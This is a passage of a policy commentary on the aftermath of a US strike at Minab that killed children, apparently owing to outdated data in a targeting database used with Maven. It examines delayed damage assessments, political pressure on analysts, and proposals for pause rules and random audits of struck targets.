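At Minab, staff finished the first two stages within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, which the sources called unprecedented for a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies that may have contributed to the error should not investigate it. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years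 and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

The official's concern about independence is reasonable, because the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database that apparently contained the wrong label and so should not decide who was to blame. But an inquiry into blame can take months, and units planning the next day's strikes need to know immediately if a type of record is unreliable. One of Cohen's sources said the two reviews could have run at the same time. Central Command also restricted access to the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still launching strikes may not have learned from them.

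Politics may also explain why the review was not ordered. In 2025 a similar third-stage assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. Sources told Cohen that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat. Training analysts to assess strikes honestly will not achieve much if they expect punishment for unwelcome findings.

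Speed matters because the same fault could affect other targets. "It was obviously old info", one source told CNN, and officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, according to the source. If US forces had struck about 3,000 targets by then, roughly 10,000 of the 13,000 had yet to be struck. Central Command could have searched the remaining list for buildings with old imagery, or for civilian sites once inside a military compound, before finding out who was at fault. It may have done so privately, but the changes to Maven became public only in September.

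*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Stopping the whole campaign in the first week of a war would have been a lot to ask, but a narrower rule could have suspended only planned strikes on buildings whose imagery was more than a few years old. That would have been less restrictive than the limits the US Air Force put on Patriot crews in 2003.

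Assessments also need to include strikes that seem to have gone well. The deaths of children at Minab made the error obvious, but a missile that destroys an empty clinic may be recorded as a successful hit on a military building. If staff investigate only the strikes that cause an outcry, they cannot calculate how often the target database is wrong. Assessors could check a random sample of struck targets against new imagery and report the errors to the people who maintain the database, the developers of Maven and the instructors who train reviewers.
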